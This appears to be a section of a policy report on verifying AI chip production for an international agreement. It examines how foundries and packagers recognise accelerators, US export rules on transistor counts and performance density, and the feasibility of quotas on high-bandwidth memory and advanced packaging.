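A quota on accelerator mask sets works only if inspectors can recognise an accelerator by physical signs, whatever the customer calls it. Some signs appear when the customer places the order, and others appear only once the chip is running.

### What shows at each stage

The foundry knows a chip's process generation from the start, because the generation determines which machines to use. Process generation rules out most of the world's chips, since cars and household appliances mostly use chips made with older processes, but it doesn't separate accelerators from phone and PC processors.

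The masks fix the die area. A Rubin die fills the scanner's 858 mm² field, while a phone processor measures about 100 mm². Multiplying the area by the process's transistor density gives an estimated transistor count. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on at most 1,716 mm² of silicon, or about 196 million per square millimetre.

The layout, which the foundry needs to make the masks, can also help identify an accelerator. An accelerator's arithmetic units sit in blocks that repeat across the die, like the 144 blocks of the H100. After fabrication, an inspector could strip the wiring from a sample die and see these blocks under a microscope. Graphics chips also have repeating blocks, so the inspector would have to work out what a block does to tell the two apart.

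An interface for HBM is harder to disguise. Each HBM4 stack needs 2,048 data connections, so Rubin's eight stacks need more than 16,000, and the logic dies have dense arrays of tiny contacts for them. Designers can't add this interface after fabrication, so its presence in the layout would reveal a plan to use HBM long before anyone attached a stack. The layout also includes the circuits for fast links to other chips, but it doesn't determine the links' final speed. The H800, for example, is a version of the H100 with slower links.

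Measuring TPP requires a working chip, as does measuring performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres.

| Sign | Earliest check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Process generation | Order | Phone and PC processors share it |
| Die area | Mask-making | Designers can split a chip into small dies |
| Estimated transistor count | Mask-making for a die, packaging for the whole chip | Other large chips have as many |
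| Repeated arithmetic blocks | Mask-making | Graphics chips have them too |
| Memory interface | Mask-making | Some accelerators don't use HBM |
| HBM in the package | Packaging | The same, and it comes late |
| Chip-to-chip links | Mask-making, but final test for their speed | The seller can change the speed |
| TPP and performance density | Final test | Inspectors need the designer's software |

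### The speed limits in US export rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences to send the fastest AI chips to China. One criterion was the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and Nvidia's H800 stayed under the limit. A year later the bureau replaced link speed with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

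The new limits are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category, which the rules call 3A090.a, if it meets either of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92

The H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824 and an area of 814 mm², giving it a performance density of 19.4, so it meets both criteria. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

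The density condition stops designers from avoiding the category by making smaller accelerators and selling more of them. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 falls outside it only if its logic dies cover more than 794 mm² (4,700 ÷ 5.92). That is nearly the area of the largest die a scanner can print, and more than three times as much silicon per unit of computing as the H100 uses.

### Why the 50-billion warning sign failed

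A foundry can't measure TPP on a wafer, so in 2023 the bureau also gave foundries a warning sign to look for. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry had to investigate the order. If it couldn't resolve its doubts, it had to ask the bureau for guidance or apply for a licence.

The 50-billion-transistor sign did not help foundries assess orders for chips with fewer transistors, which could still exceed the performance limits. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 198 per billion transistors. A smaller chip with the same ratio would reach a TPP of 4,800 with about 24 billion transistors.

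Packaging made evasion easier because a customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have an OSAT combine them into a chip that exceeded the limits, without the foundry ever seeing the finished product. By the time the bureau concluded that this risk was "not hypothetical", dies that TSMC had made for another company had reached Huawei.

The bureau gave two reasons not to rely on the design files that foundries hold. Contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design, and even with permission it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file. The bureau preferred process generation, which the foundry can verify immediately, and transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can verify together.

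### The foundry rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now requires a foundry or OSAT exporting an advanced logic chip to presume that it is a 3A090.a data-centre accelerator unless shown otherwise. "Advanced" covers any logic chip from the 16/14 nm process generation or newer, and any with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the silicon surface. The presumption therefore initially covers phone processors and network chips as well as accelerators.

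The foundry or OSAT can rebut the presumption in any of three ways:

- **Designer.** The US government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized".
- **Foundry packaging.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests to a low transistor count.
- **OSAT packaging.** An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

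A low count means fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package, with or without HBM. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The count in the attestation is an estimate, calculated by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density that its process allows and adding up the results for all dies in the package. This addresses attempts to get under the limit by splitting a chip into small dies, provided that the company attesting does the packaging and reports honestly.

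The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Apple and Qualcomm. The bureau and other agencies considered each company's export record, ownership, headquarters and ability to prevent diversion. The list of approved OSATs had 24 names, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* notes that there is no similar list of approved foundries.

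An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a close US ally, has no parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and agrees to give the foundry information about itself and its chips. The foundry passes this information to the bureau every quarter. Each report lists the designer, its products, their model numbers if known, and the quantity sold. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due by the end of May.

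The foundry also completes a vetting form on each authorized designer. It covers whether the company is genuine, whether it matches a name on US lists of restricted parties, and whether anything looks odd, such as a freight company as the final destination or a buyer paying too much.

The bureau put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and there are many more designers and OSATs. An international count could use the same reports with little change, but they currently cover only authorized designers, not approved ones. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are approved designers, so the reports omit the companies that order most of the world's accelerators. The bureau can require reporting on approved designers too, but only if it has a security or foreign policy concern about them.

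### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked for several exemptions in its formal comments. One was for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for AI training. If the bureau was worried about small chips with HBM, the association suggested limiting this exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies.

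That condition matters more as chips improve. Rubin delivers about 417 TPP per billion transistors, so a chip with 10 billion transistors and the same ratio would have a TPP of about 4,200, a quarter of an H100's. A customer could try to link many of these chips. An agreement could limit the exemption to chips without fast links, and most phone processors would qualify.

The association also asked for relief for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. In case the bureau still wanted some control, the association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per shared run for each end user. Typical prototypes are small, but the suggested exemption doesn't limit die size. Ten wafers could hold about 630 H100-sized dies, or about 440 working ones at a yield of 70 percent. An agreement that monitored clusters above 16 H100s could allow such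 an exemption only if it also capped the total area of each customer's dies.

The association's point about timing shows a weakness in the rule. A foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafers, when the finished package doesn't exist yet, so the OSAT can attest only to a plan. The association wanted to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSATs, but an agreement would do better to add a second attestation after packaging. The association also argued that companies that only test chips can't verify the transistor count, so the attestation should come from whoever does the packaging.

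Granting other requests from the association would weaken an agreement less. The association wanted to exempt test chips that foundries make to check their own processes, provided the chips return to the foundry after packaging. It also asked the bureau to exclude dummy transistors, which don't compute but help the factory process the wafer evenly. Since the rule estimates the transistor count from process and area, excluding them should not change the result.

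### What changed in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end of the easy route to authorized status from 13 April 2026 to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer can be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. A company that applied on 31 December would lose the status at the end of June 2027 unless the bureau had approved it by then. The bureau expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

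A larger change took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it removes both transistor-count routes for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any of three groups of countries that US rules treat as higher risk (including China and Russia). These designers' foundries and OSATs can now rebut the presumption only if the designer is approved or authorized.

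The United States closed the outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) route because of evasion. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split a design so that each part stayed under the transistor limit, then ordered the parts from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. Small, legitimate designers without approved status had also relied on the OSAT route. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean.

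The November rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, for 3A090.a chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. This restores a global requirement that in 2025 came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of limits on chip exports. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were then unsure which parts still applied. The bureau has now formally withdrawn the Diffusion Rule.

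Designers in some friendly countries are affected as well. Israeli companies can't qualify as authorized designers, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that don't already have approval (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

The same rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending controlled chips to a data centre that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries access over the internet to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s or 86 Rubins, and 47 times the level at which the MIRI draft would require a cluster to be monitored.

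Since January 2025, the bureau has relied less on a chip's technical features and more on who designed it. This suits a government that wants to deny chips to particular buyers and can choose whom it trusts. An agreement between the United States and China could hardly use a list of trusted designers drawn up by one side, and it would also need to count the trusted companies' chips, so it would depend more on technical features.

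### Six hard cases

The table below applies the 30-billion limit and the speed limits to six real chips, as if an unknown company had designed each one. The transistor counts come from the chips' makers, and the approximate TPP figures are calculated from published speeds.

| Chip | Use | Transistors | TPP | 30-billion limit | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phone processor | 19 billion | 280 | Cleared | Cleared |
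| Apple M3 Max | Laptop processor | 92 billion | Under 1,000 | Presumed accelerator | Cleared |
| Nvidia Spectrum-4 | Network switch | 100 billion | Close to zero | Presumed accelerator | Cleared |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Gaming GPU | 76 billion | 5,300 | Presumed accelerator | Controlled |
| AMD MI300X | Accelerator with small dies | 146 billion | 20,900 | Presumed accelerator, if someone counts the whole package | Controlled |
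| Groq's first chip | Accelerator without HBM | 27 billion | 6,000 | Cleared | Controlled |

The transistor limit wrongly covers the laptop processor and the network switch. Neither has HBM, but both exceed even the 40-billion-transistor limit planned for chips without it in 2029. Apple and Nvidia are approved designers, so these two chips don't have to pass the transistor test. A small company with a similar chip would need to become an approved designer or get a licence, even though the chip is useless for AI training.

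Inspectors could rule out switch chips and laptop processors as AI accelerators by examining their layouts. Most of a switch chip consists of circuits for moving data, and a laptop processor divides its area among several kinds of core. Testing the total processing performance (TPP) of a sample would settle any remaining doubt.

Gaming GPUs are harder to classify because definitions of an AI chip differ. The MIRI draft defines AI chips by the purpose of their design, so it would exclude the RTX 4090, which Nvidia designed for games. Yet 48 RTX 4090s have the same TPP as 16 H100s. They lack the HBM and fast links of data-centre accelerators, so a cluster of them would train large models less efficiently than its TPP implies. But if an agreement excluded gaming GPUs, developers would have a reason to use them. A limit on each chip's TPP would be easier to apply than a judgement about what its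 designer intended.

An AI accelerator built from small dies can be hard for a foundry to recognize. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each, made on a 5 nm process, and each has well under 30 billion transistors. A foundry that made only those dies would see modest chips, even though each has a TPP of about 2,600 and a performance density of about 23, enough to exceed the speed limits by itself. The larger dies underneath connect the compute dies to memory. The foundry could find the HBM interface in their layout, but only if the customer ordered them from the same foundry.

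Groq's chip is the only one the transistor test misses completely. The American company had it made on a 14 nm process, where even a 725 mm² die holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. Groq used memory on the die instead of HBM. Each chip has only 230 MB, so users need hundreds of them to run a large model. A search for HBM would also miss it, along with accelerators that use the ordinary memory found in PCs and phones. Its arithmetic blocks are the only feature of the layout that identifies it as an AI accelerator before final testing.

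For a count, the signs that are easy to check are best for choosing which designs to examine, and TPP is best for deciding which of those are accelerators. Missing an accelerator is worse than flagging another chip by mistake, because an inspector can clear a laptop processor once and then classify it correctly for years. The number of designs to examine would also stay manageable, because the high price of mask sets limits how many designs are made.

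Independent testing has a precedent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences case by case for some chips bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a third party to verify those chips' performance in the United States first. An agreement could apply the same requirement to a sample from every registered design.

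### Why the limits age

Accelerators become faster for the same number of transistors, so a fixed transistor limit lets through more computing power each year. The most powerful chip that can stay under a limit is roughly

TPP at the limit = transistors allowed × TPP per transistor

| Design | TPP per billion transistors | TPP at 30 billion | TPP at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 198 | 5,900 | 7,900 |
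| Rubin (2026) | 417 | 12,500 | 16,700 |

With Rubin's ratio, a chip under the 40-billion limit planned for 2029 could therefore be faster than an H100. These are upper estimates, because few designs pack transistors as densely as the process allows. The rule's estimate therefore usually exceeds the real count, which makes the limit tighter in practice. A small chip also has less room left for arithmetic once it has its connections to memory and other chips. But even with half of Rubin's ratio, a chip of 30 billion transistors would exceed a TPP of 4,800.

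Lowering the transistor limit would cover more ordinary chips, whose transistor counts are also rising. Apple's phone processors went from 15 billion transistors in 2021 to 19 billion in 2023, or about 12.5 percent a year. At that rate they would pass 30 billion around 2027 and 40 billion around 2030, which may be why the bureau scheduled higher limits for chips without HBM. No schedule can both exempt phones and catch accelerators for long, because the limit would have to rise for one and fall for the other.

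Negotiators face less pressure to raise the speed limits. A phone processor's TPP of 280 is less than a fifth of 1,600, so they could leave the limits unchanged for years without covering phones. Gaming GPUs have already exceeded the limits, and designers still aim just below whatever number the rules set. After the RTX 4090 exceeded the 4,800 limit, Nvidia made the 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

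Regulators can respond to such chips quickly only if they don't have to renegotiate a treaty each time. The bureau has revised its rules for AI chips almost every year since 2022, sometimes more than once a year. By contrast, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its lists of chemicals until November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents, 20 months after an attacker used one in England.

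The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let governments change its limits on AI training after it takes effect, and it requires only a few governments to agree so that changes can be quick. Limits on chips could work the same way, with the numbers in an annex that a technical body reviews every year. But because the draft's Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep an outdated number in place. Negotiators could avoid this by having the technical body's annual proposal take effect unless both governments reject it.

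## High-bandwidth memory

AI accelerators use nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so inspectors who track it mostly don't have to decide which units are for AI, as they do with logic dies. Patel, Xie and Bennett write in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025) that all leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM. But designers choose how much HBM to put beside each processor, so counting it doesn't directly give the number of accelerators.

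### How a maker builds a stack

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, and makers print both on the same production lines. For HBM, the maker also etches thousands of narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and data between layers. The maker then fixes the wafer to a carrier, grinds it until the ends of the vias show, and adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. The vias take up room, and Patel and colleagues found that an SK Hynix DDR4 chip, which is ordinary memory, holds 85 percent more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3.

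Bonding machines stack the thinned dies, usually 8 or 12 of them, on the base die. The stack that TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes, made by Micron, has 12 dies of 24 gigabits each, or 12 × 24 ÷ 8 = 36 GB. Any of the bonds can fail. If a share s of bonds succeeds, the share of n-layer stacks that work is

Y = sⁿ

If 99 percent of bonds succeed, about 92 percent of eight-layer stacks and 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work. Patel and colleagues call this model overly simple because small misalignments add up in taller stacks. They also think makers lose more dies at the wafer stage than in stacking. Makers test the finished stacks and ship the good ones to a packaging plant.

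Rejects would cause inspectors the same trouble at a memory plant as at a foundry, but each stack has exactly one base die, which provides an extra check. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so inspectors could use TSMC's records to work out the maximum number of HBM4 stacks SK Hynix could have made.

Stacks should be counted before they leave the plant because they are small and light. Each is about 11 mm square and less than a millimetre thick, and weighs roughly a fifth of a gram. Without packing, the 8 million stacks for a million Rubins would weigh less than two tonnes.

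### Plants, shares and expansion

SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea. Micron makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan, and chose Singapore for a new HBM packaging plant. Inspectors would therefore need permission from governments beyond those of the makers' home countries.

Counterpoint Research gives SK Hynix 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33 percent. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein derived these figures from Korean export statistics, which break HBM down by region. This separates the two companies because Samsung packages its stacks in South Chungcheong, while SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi.

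Outsiders can already use these statistics to track HBM exports each month by value, weight and destination. Malaysia, for example, received 22 percent of Korea's HBM exports in September. But the statistics don't show how much each company makes. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies had nearly equal HBM sales in the second quarter, about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's shares. An agreement would need the makers' own shipment records.

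All three makers are expanding. SK hynix (2026) plans to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to begin full-scale operation of the first phase of a new site at Yongin in 2027. It also intends to double its total memory capacity over five years, according to 권 (2026). TrendForce reports that Samsung aims to double its HBM shipments in 2027. UBS expects Samsung to pass SK hynix that year, with 41 percent of HBM bits to SK hynix's 39 percent.

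### A shortage that resembles a cap

A cap on a production step only has an effect when the step has no spare capacity, as is the case for HBM. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). An agreement that froze HBM output at its 2026 level would affect chip designers as soon as the planned expansions failed to arrive.

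Forecasts of such shortages can change within months. In February 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* still described supply and demand as converging. Negotiators should therefore not rely on the shortage lasting, although SK Hynix expects it to continue through 2030.

The shortage also shows how designers would respond to a cap. Nvidia announced its next large accelerator, Rubin Ultra, with 1 TB of memory. It has since tested versions with 192 GB and 256 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. SK Hynix explained such changes as an attempt to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. The 1 TB announced for one Rubin Ultra would be enough for five with 192 GB each.

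### What a memory count says about chips

The number of accelerators N that a quantity of HBM can support is at most

N = (Q × y) ÷ m

where Q is the memory in gigabytes, m the memory per chip, and y the share of packages that work, because a failed package usually takes its memory with it. Inspectors could measure Q at three companies. The designers decide m.

Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. At 141 GB each, they contain almost 99 million GB of HBM. The table shows how many other accelerators that much memory could supply, ignoring packaging losses and differences between HBM generations.

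| Accelerator | HBM per chip | Chips from 99 million GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 1.2 million |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 700,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, smallest tested version | 192 GB | 510,000 |
| Nvidia B300 or Rubin | 288 GB | 340,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 230,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, as announced | 1,024 GB | 96,000 |

The figure for AMD's MI455X comes from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. A given amount of memory could supply nearly 13 times as many H100s as full Rubin Ultras. Inspectors could greatly narrow this range if they knew which products the memory went into, but they would have to learn that from the packaging plant or the designer.

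A cap on HBM would loosen over time, as a cap on packages does, because newer chips get more computing power from the same amount of memory. The memory in 700,000 H200s would supply only about half as many Rubins, but those Rubins would amount to about 3 million H100-equivalents, over four times as much computing power as the H200s.

Designers can also get 1.5 times as many stacks from the same number of DRAM dies by replacing 12-layer stacks with eight-layer ones, at a price per gigabyte 10 to 20 percent higher, according to 이, in *일단 물량부터 달라"…HBM 품귀에 엔비디아도 눈높이 낮췄다*. A shorter stack holds less, but it has the same number of connections to the processor, so it can be just as fast. A quota on the number of stacks would instead encourage makers to build taller ones.

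A quota counted in DRAM dies wouldn't limit memory to a fixed amount either. HBM4E, the next type of memory, uses 32-gigabit dies instead of 24-gigabit ones, so eight of them hold 32 GB, nearly as much as the 36 GB in a 12-layer HBM4 stack. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK Hynix expects the larger dies to offset much of the effect of removing layers. Gigabytes are probably the best unit for a quota, with stacks as a second count.

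Published specifications are a poor source for m. *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026) cites a DigiTimes report that most Rubin products will keep 12-layer memory. But Nvidia has lowered the memory of its eight-Rubin board from 2.3 TB to 2 TB, or about 250 GB per chip, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). Nvidia may have used smaller stacks, or it may have switched off one of each chip's eight stacks. If it switched one off, each chip still uses up 288 GB of HBM, and an inspector who relied on the new specification would overestimate the number of chips Nvidia could have made by about 15 percent.

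### Building accelerators without HBM

A designer under an HBM quota could use other memory. The cost is easiest to see when a model answers one user, because the processor has to read all the weights for each token. Its speed can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. For a model with 70 GB of weights, the limits are:

| Product | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second for one user |
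|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 274 |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | GDDR7 graphics memory | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 23 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | LPDDR5X, the type used in phones | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | 4 |

The bandwidth figures are from Nvidia. The Rubin figure is the one Nvidia has published since September 2026, down from 22 TB/s. On this work, a chip with graphics memory runs at about a third of the speed of an H200, and a chip with phone memory runs at less than a tenth. Serving many users together raises the total output of all four products, but memory bandwidth still limits the increase.

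Processing a long prompt needs much less memory bandwidth than generating an answer, because a chip can process many tokens in each pass over the weights. Arithmetic speed is usually the limit instead. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prompt processing with 128 GB of graphics memory and 60 percent of Rubin's headline speed on four-bit numbers. A data centre could pair such chips with a smaller number of HBM accelerators that generate the answers. An HBM cap would encourage this pairing, which would let each gigabyte of HBM support more inference.

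Other designers keep the model in memory on the logic die. This memory is extremely fast, but it takes up far more silicon per gigabyte than high-bandwidth memory. A single H200 can hold a 70 GB model, while the same model needs at least 305 of Groq's 230 MB chips, which would take more than four wafers even if every chip worked. The American company Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole wafer of TSMC's 5 nm process and fits 44 GB of memory on it, so the model would need two wafers.

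In August 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed designs without HBM as offering inferior performance. Such designs have since found large buyers. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. Both companies' chips answer a single user faster than GPUs. These designs still need a great deal of logic silicon, so a limit on HBM would work better alongside a limit on logic dies or total processing performance (TPP).

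### Stockpiles and converted production lines

Designers could stockpile HBM before a quota took effect. Nvidia's HBM stock was modest at the end of its financial year in January 2026. It held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that about three-quarters of Nvidia's inventory was for data-centre GPUs and that HBM made up about half of that part. This implies roughly $1.4 billion of HBM, or 12 days of world output at the late-2025 rate. Epoch's low and high assumptions give 6 to 18 days.

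The shortage keeps such stocks small, but they could grow if a deadline were announced. In December 2024, as US controls were about to take effect, Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI. An HBM3E stack has half as many data connections as an HBM4 stack and does not fit a processor designed for HBM4, so a designer would have to keep making the older processor to use up HBM3E stocks.

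A DRAM maker could also convert ordinary production lines to HBM. It would need grinders, more capacity for adding bumps, and etching, deposition and plating machines for the through-silicon vias (TSVs). Patel and colleagues identify the TSV machines as the main bottleneck, and the industry now measures HBM capacity by them. Inspectors could therefore register these machines and check whether they were running, much as they would with EUV scanners.

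Makers can also switch lines from HBM to ordinary memory. When a technical fault delayed SK Hynix's HBM4 in 2026, the company moved capacity to ordinary memory for servers and phones. A maker that did the same under a quota would still own the TSV tools, and could return to HBM much faster than it could build a plant. Seals on the unused tools would at least warn other governments of a switch back. Outside the three HBM makers, the main company with lines it could convert to HBM is China's CXMT, which had 9 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

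Stacking also depends on equipment suppliers. Until late 2024, SK Hynix bought all its HBM bonding machines from one Korean company, Hanmi. After SK Hynix ordered some from a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers in April 2025. Patel and colleagues judged that without them SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its main HBM products within months, perhaps weeks. SK Hynix placed a small new order and the engineers returned, so this judgment was never tested. Several other companies now offer such machines.

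### The US export control of December 2024

The United States already restricts HBM, for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024. It placed HBM in the control-list entry that covers data-centre accelerators, as category 3A090.c, and most companies had until 31 December to comply, according to the bureau's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024).

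The rule controls memory with a bandwidth density (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Micron reports more than 2.8 TB/s for its HBM4 stack, which has an area of about 121 mm², so its density is at least 23 GB/s per square millimetre. A typical GDDR7 chip reaches about 0.8. The threshold therefore clearly separates HBM from graphics memory, and regulators have had far less trouble with it than with transistor counts.

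The control also covers HBM made abroad, according to the law firm Thompson Hine, because the foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to foreign goods made with American technology. It therefore applies to HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in Korea. A licence exception allows some shipments to American and allied companies operating in the restricted countries.

The export control on HBM denies China access. A Korean maker needs a licence to send one stack to China, but it can sell an unlimited number to Nvidia's packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's May 2026 description of the Chinese market as effectively closed to HBM suppliers is true only of separate stacks. HBM inside a finished accelerator falls under the rules for that accelerator, and since January 2026 the bureau has considered licences for some accelerators case by case. If Nvidia sold its 700,000 stored H200s to China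 under such licences, China would receive almost 99 million GB of HBM.

Patel and colleagues also reported in 2025 that buyers in China were removing HBM from packages that intermediaries had made for this purpose. A quota would be less vulnerable to this workaround because it would count the stacks when they left the memory maker, regardless of how they were later packaged. It could use the American definition of HBM, which chip designers have no obvious way around.

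### A quota and the memory makers' other customers

Unlike a cap on advanced logic wafers, which would take chips away from phone makers, a cap on HBM would probably leave more memory for other buyers. HBM takes up roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers, so if an agreement halved HBM output and makers used the freed wafers for ordinary memory, the supply of ordinary memory wafers would rise by about 17 percent. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) describes how the current shift toward HBM has left other buyers short.

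Under a cap, HBM makers would lose less revenue than HBM's prominence suggests. HBM brought in 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue at the end of 2024. By the third quarter of 2026 it was about 14 percent, if Bernstein's estimate is right and SK Hynix's DRAM revenue was $55.3 billion, as *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports. HBM's share of Samsung's DRAM revenue was about 12 percent. Ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that a gigabit of it cost more than a gigabit of HBM, according to Bloomingbit (2026), although HBM is harder to make.

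That calculation may not hold for long. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121 percent in 2027. Ordinary memory also depends on AI, since servers will account for 56 percent of memory revenue in 2026, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Fewer accelerators would mean fewer servers, and memory makers could lose much more from falling DRAM prices than from lost HBM sales.

SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers for more than half of its total output in 2027 and 2028. The customers pay deposits, and the contracts usually run for five years. A quota that began during those years would need a clause releasing memory makers from any deliveries it prevented.

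The three companies would then have to divide the quota, and their market shares have changed too quickly for any base year to look neutral. SK Hynix had 64 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung had 15 percent, but Samsung was ahead in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bernstein. SK Hynix would want the earlier date and Samsung the later one, while Micron could argue that either would freeze its share just as it was adding capacity.

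### Korea's position

South Korea would have more influence over an HBM quota than any other government, since Samsung and SK Hynix earn more than four-fifths of HBM revenue. It would also have more to lose, because the quota would limit an industry on which many of its voters' savings depend. When SK Hynix published its results in October 2026, its shares rose 11 percent, Samsung's rose 9 percent, and the main Korean stock index gained 6.6 percent in a day.

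The United States could apply pressure through the foreign direct product rule. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the rule as forcing "de facto compliance" by other countries. Korean companies accepted the loss of Chinese HBM buyers when American customers were ready to buy everything they made. A quota would also restrict sales to those American customers, and no other buyer could replace them.

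Korea also has interests in China. SK Hynix makes ordinary DRAM in Wuxi, and in October 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly seeking long-term contracts for server memory from both Korean makers, some running through 2035. The MIRI draft would at first give seats on its Executive Council only to the United States and China. Korea would then have to enforce most of an HBM quota it had no vote in setting, so its government could reasonably ask for a seat before admitting inspectors.

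## Advanced packaging

Packaging joins high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the logic dies, and it is the first production step whose output is an accelerator. Inspectors at a packaging plant could therefore count accelerators directly, with fewer assumptions than a count of wafers, dies or gigabytes needs. Inspectors at a memory plant, for example, can't tell how many accelerators the plant's HBM will go into, because designers decide how much memory each chip gets.

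### How TSMC assembles an accelerator

CoWoS begins with the interposer, the thin layer that connects the logic dies to the memory. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a sheet of silicon. A factory makes several on one 300 mm wafer by etching vertical holes, filling them with copper and building layers of wiring on top. It then adds tiny solder-capped copper pillars to hold the dies, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis*.

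Bonding machines then place logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, using only parts that have passed their tests. An oven melts the solder to fix them in place. According to WikiChip, the plant next thins the wafer until the ends of the copper-filled holes show, adds larger solder bumps, and cuts the wafer into modules. It mounts each module on a substrate, and test machines check the finished package. Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing.

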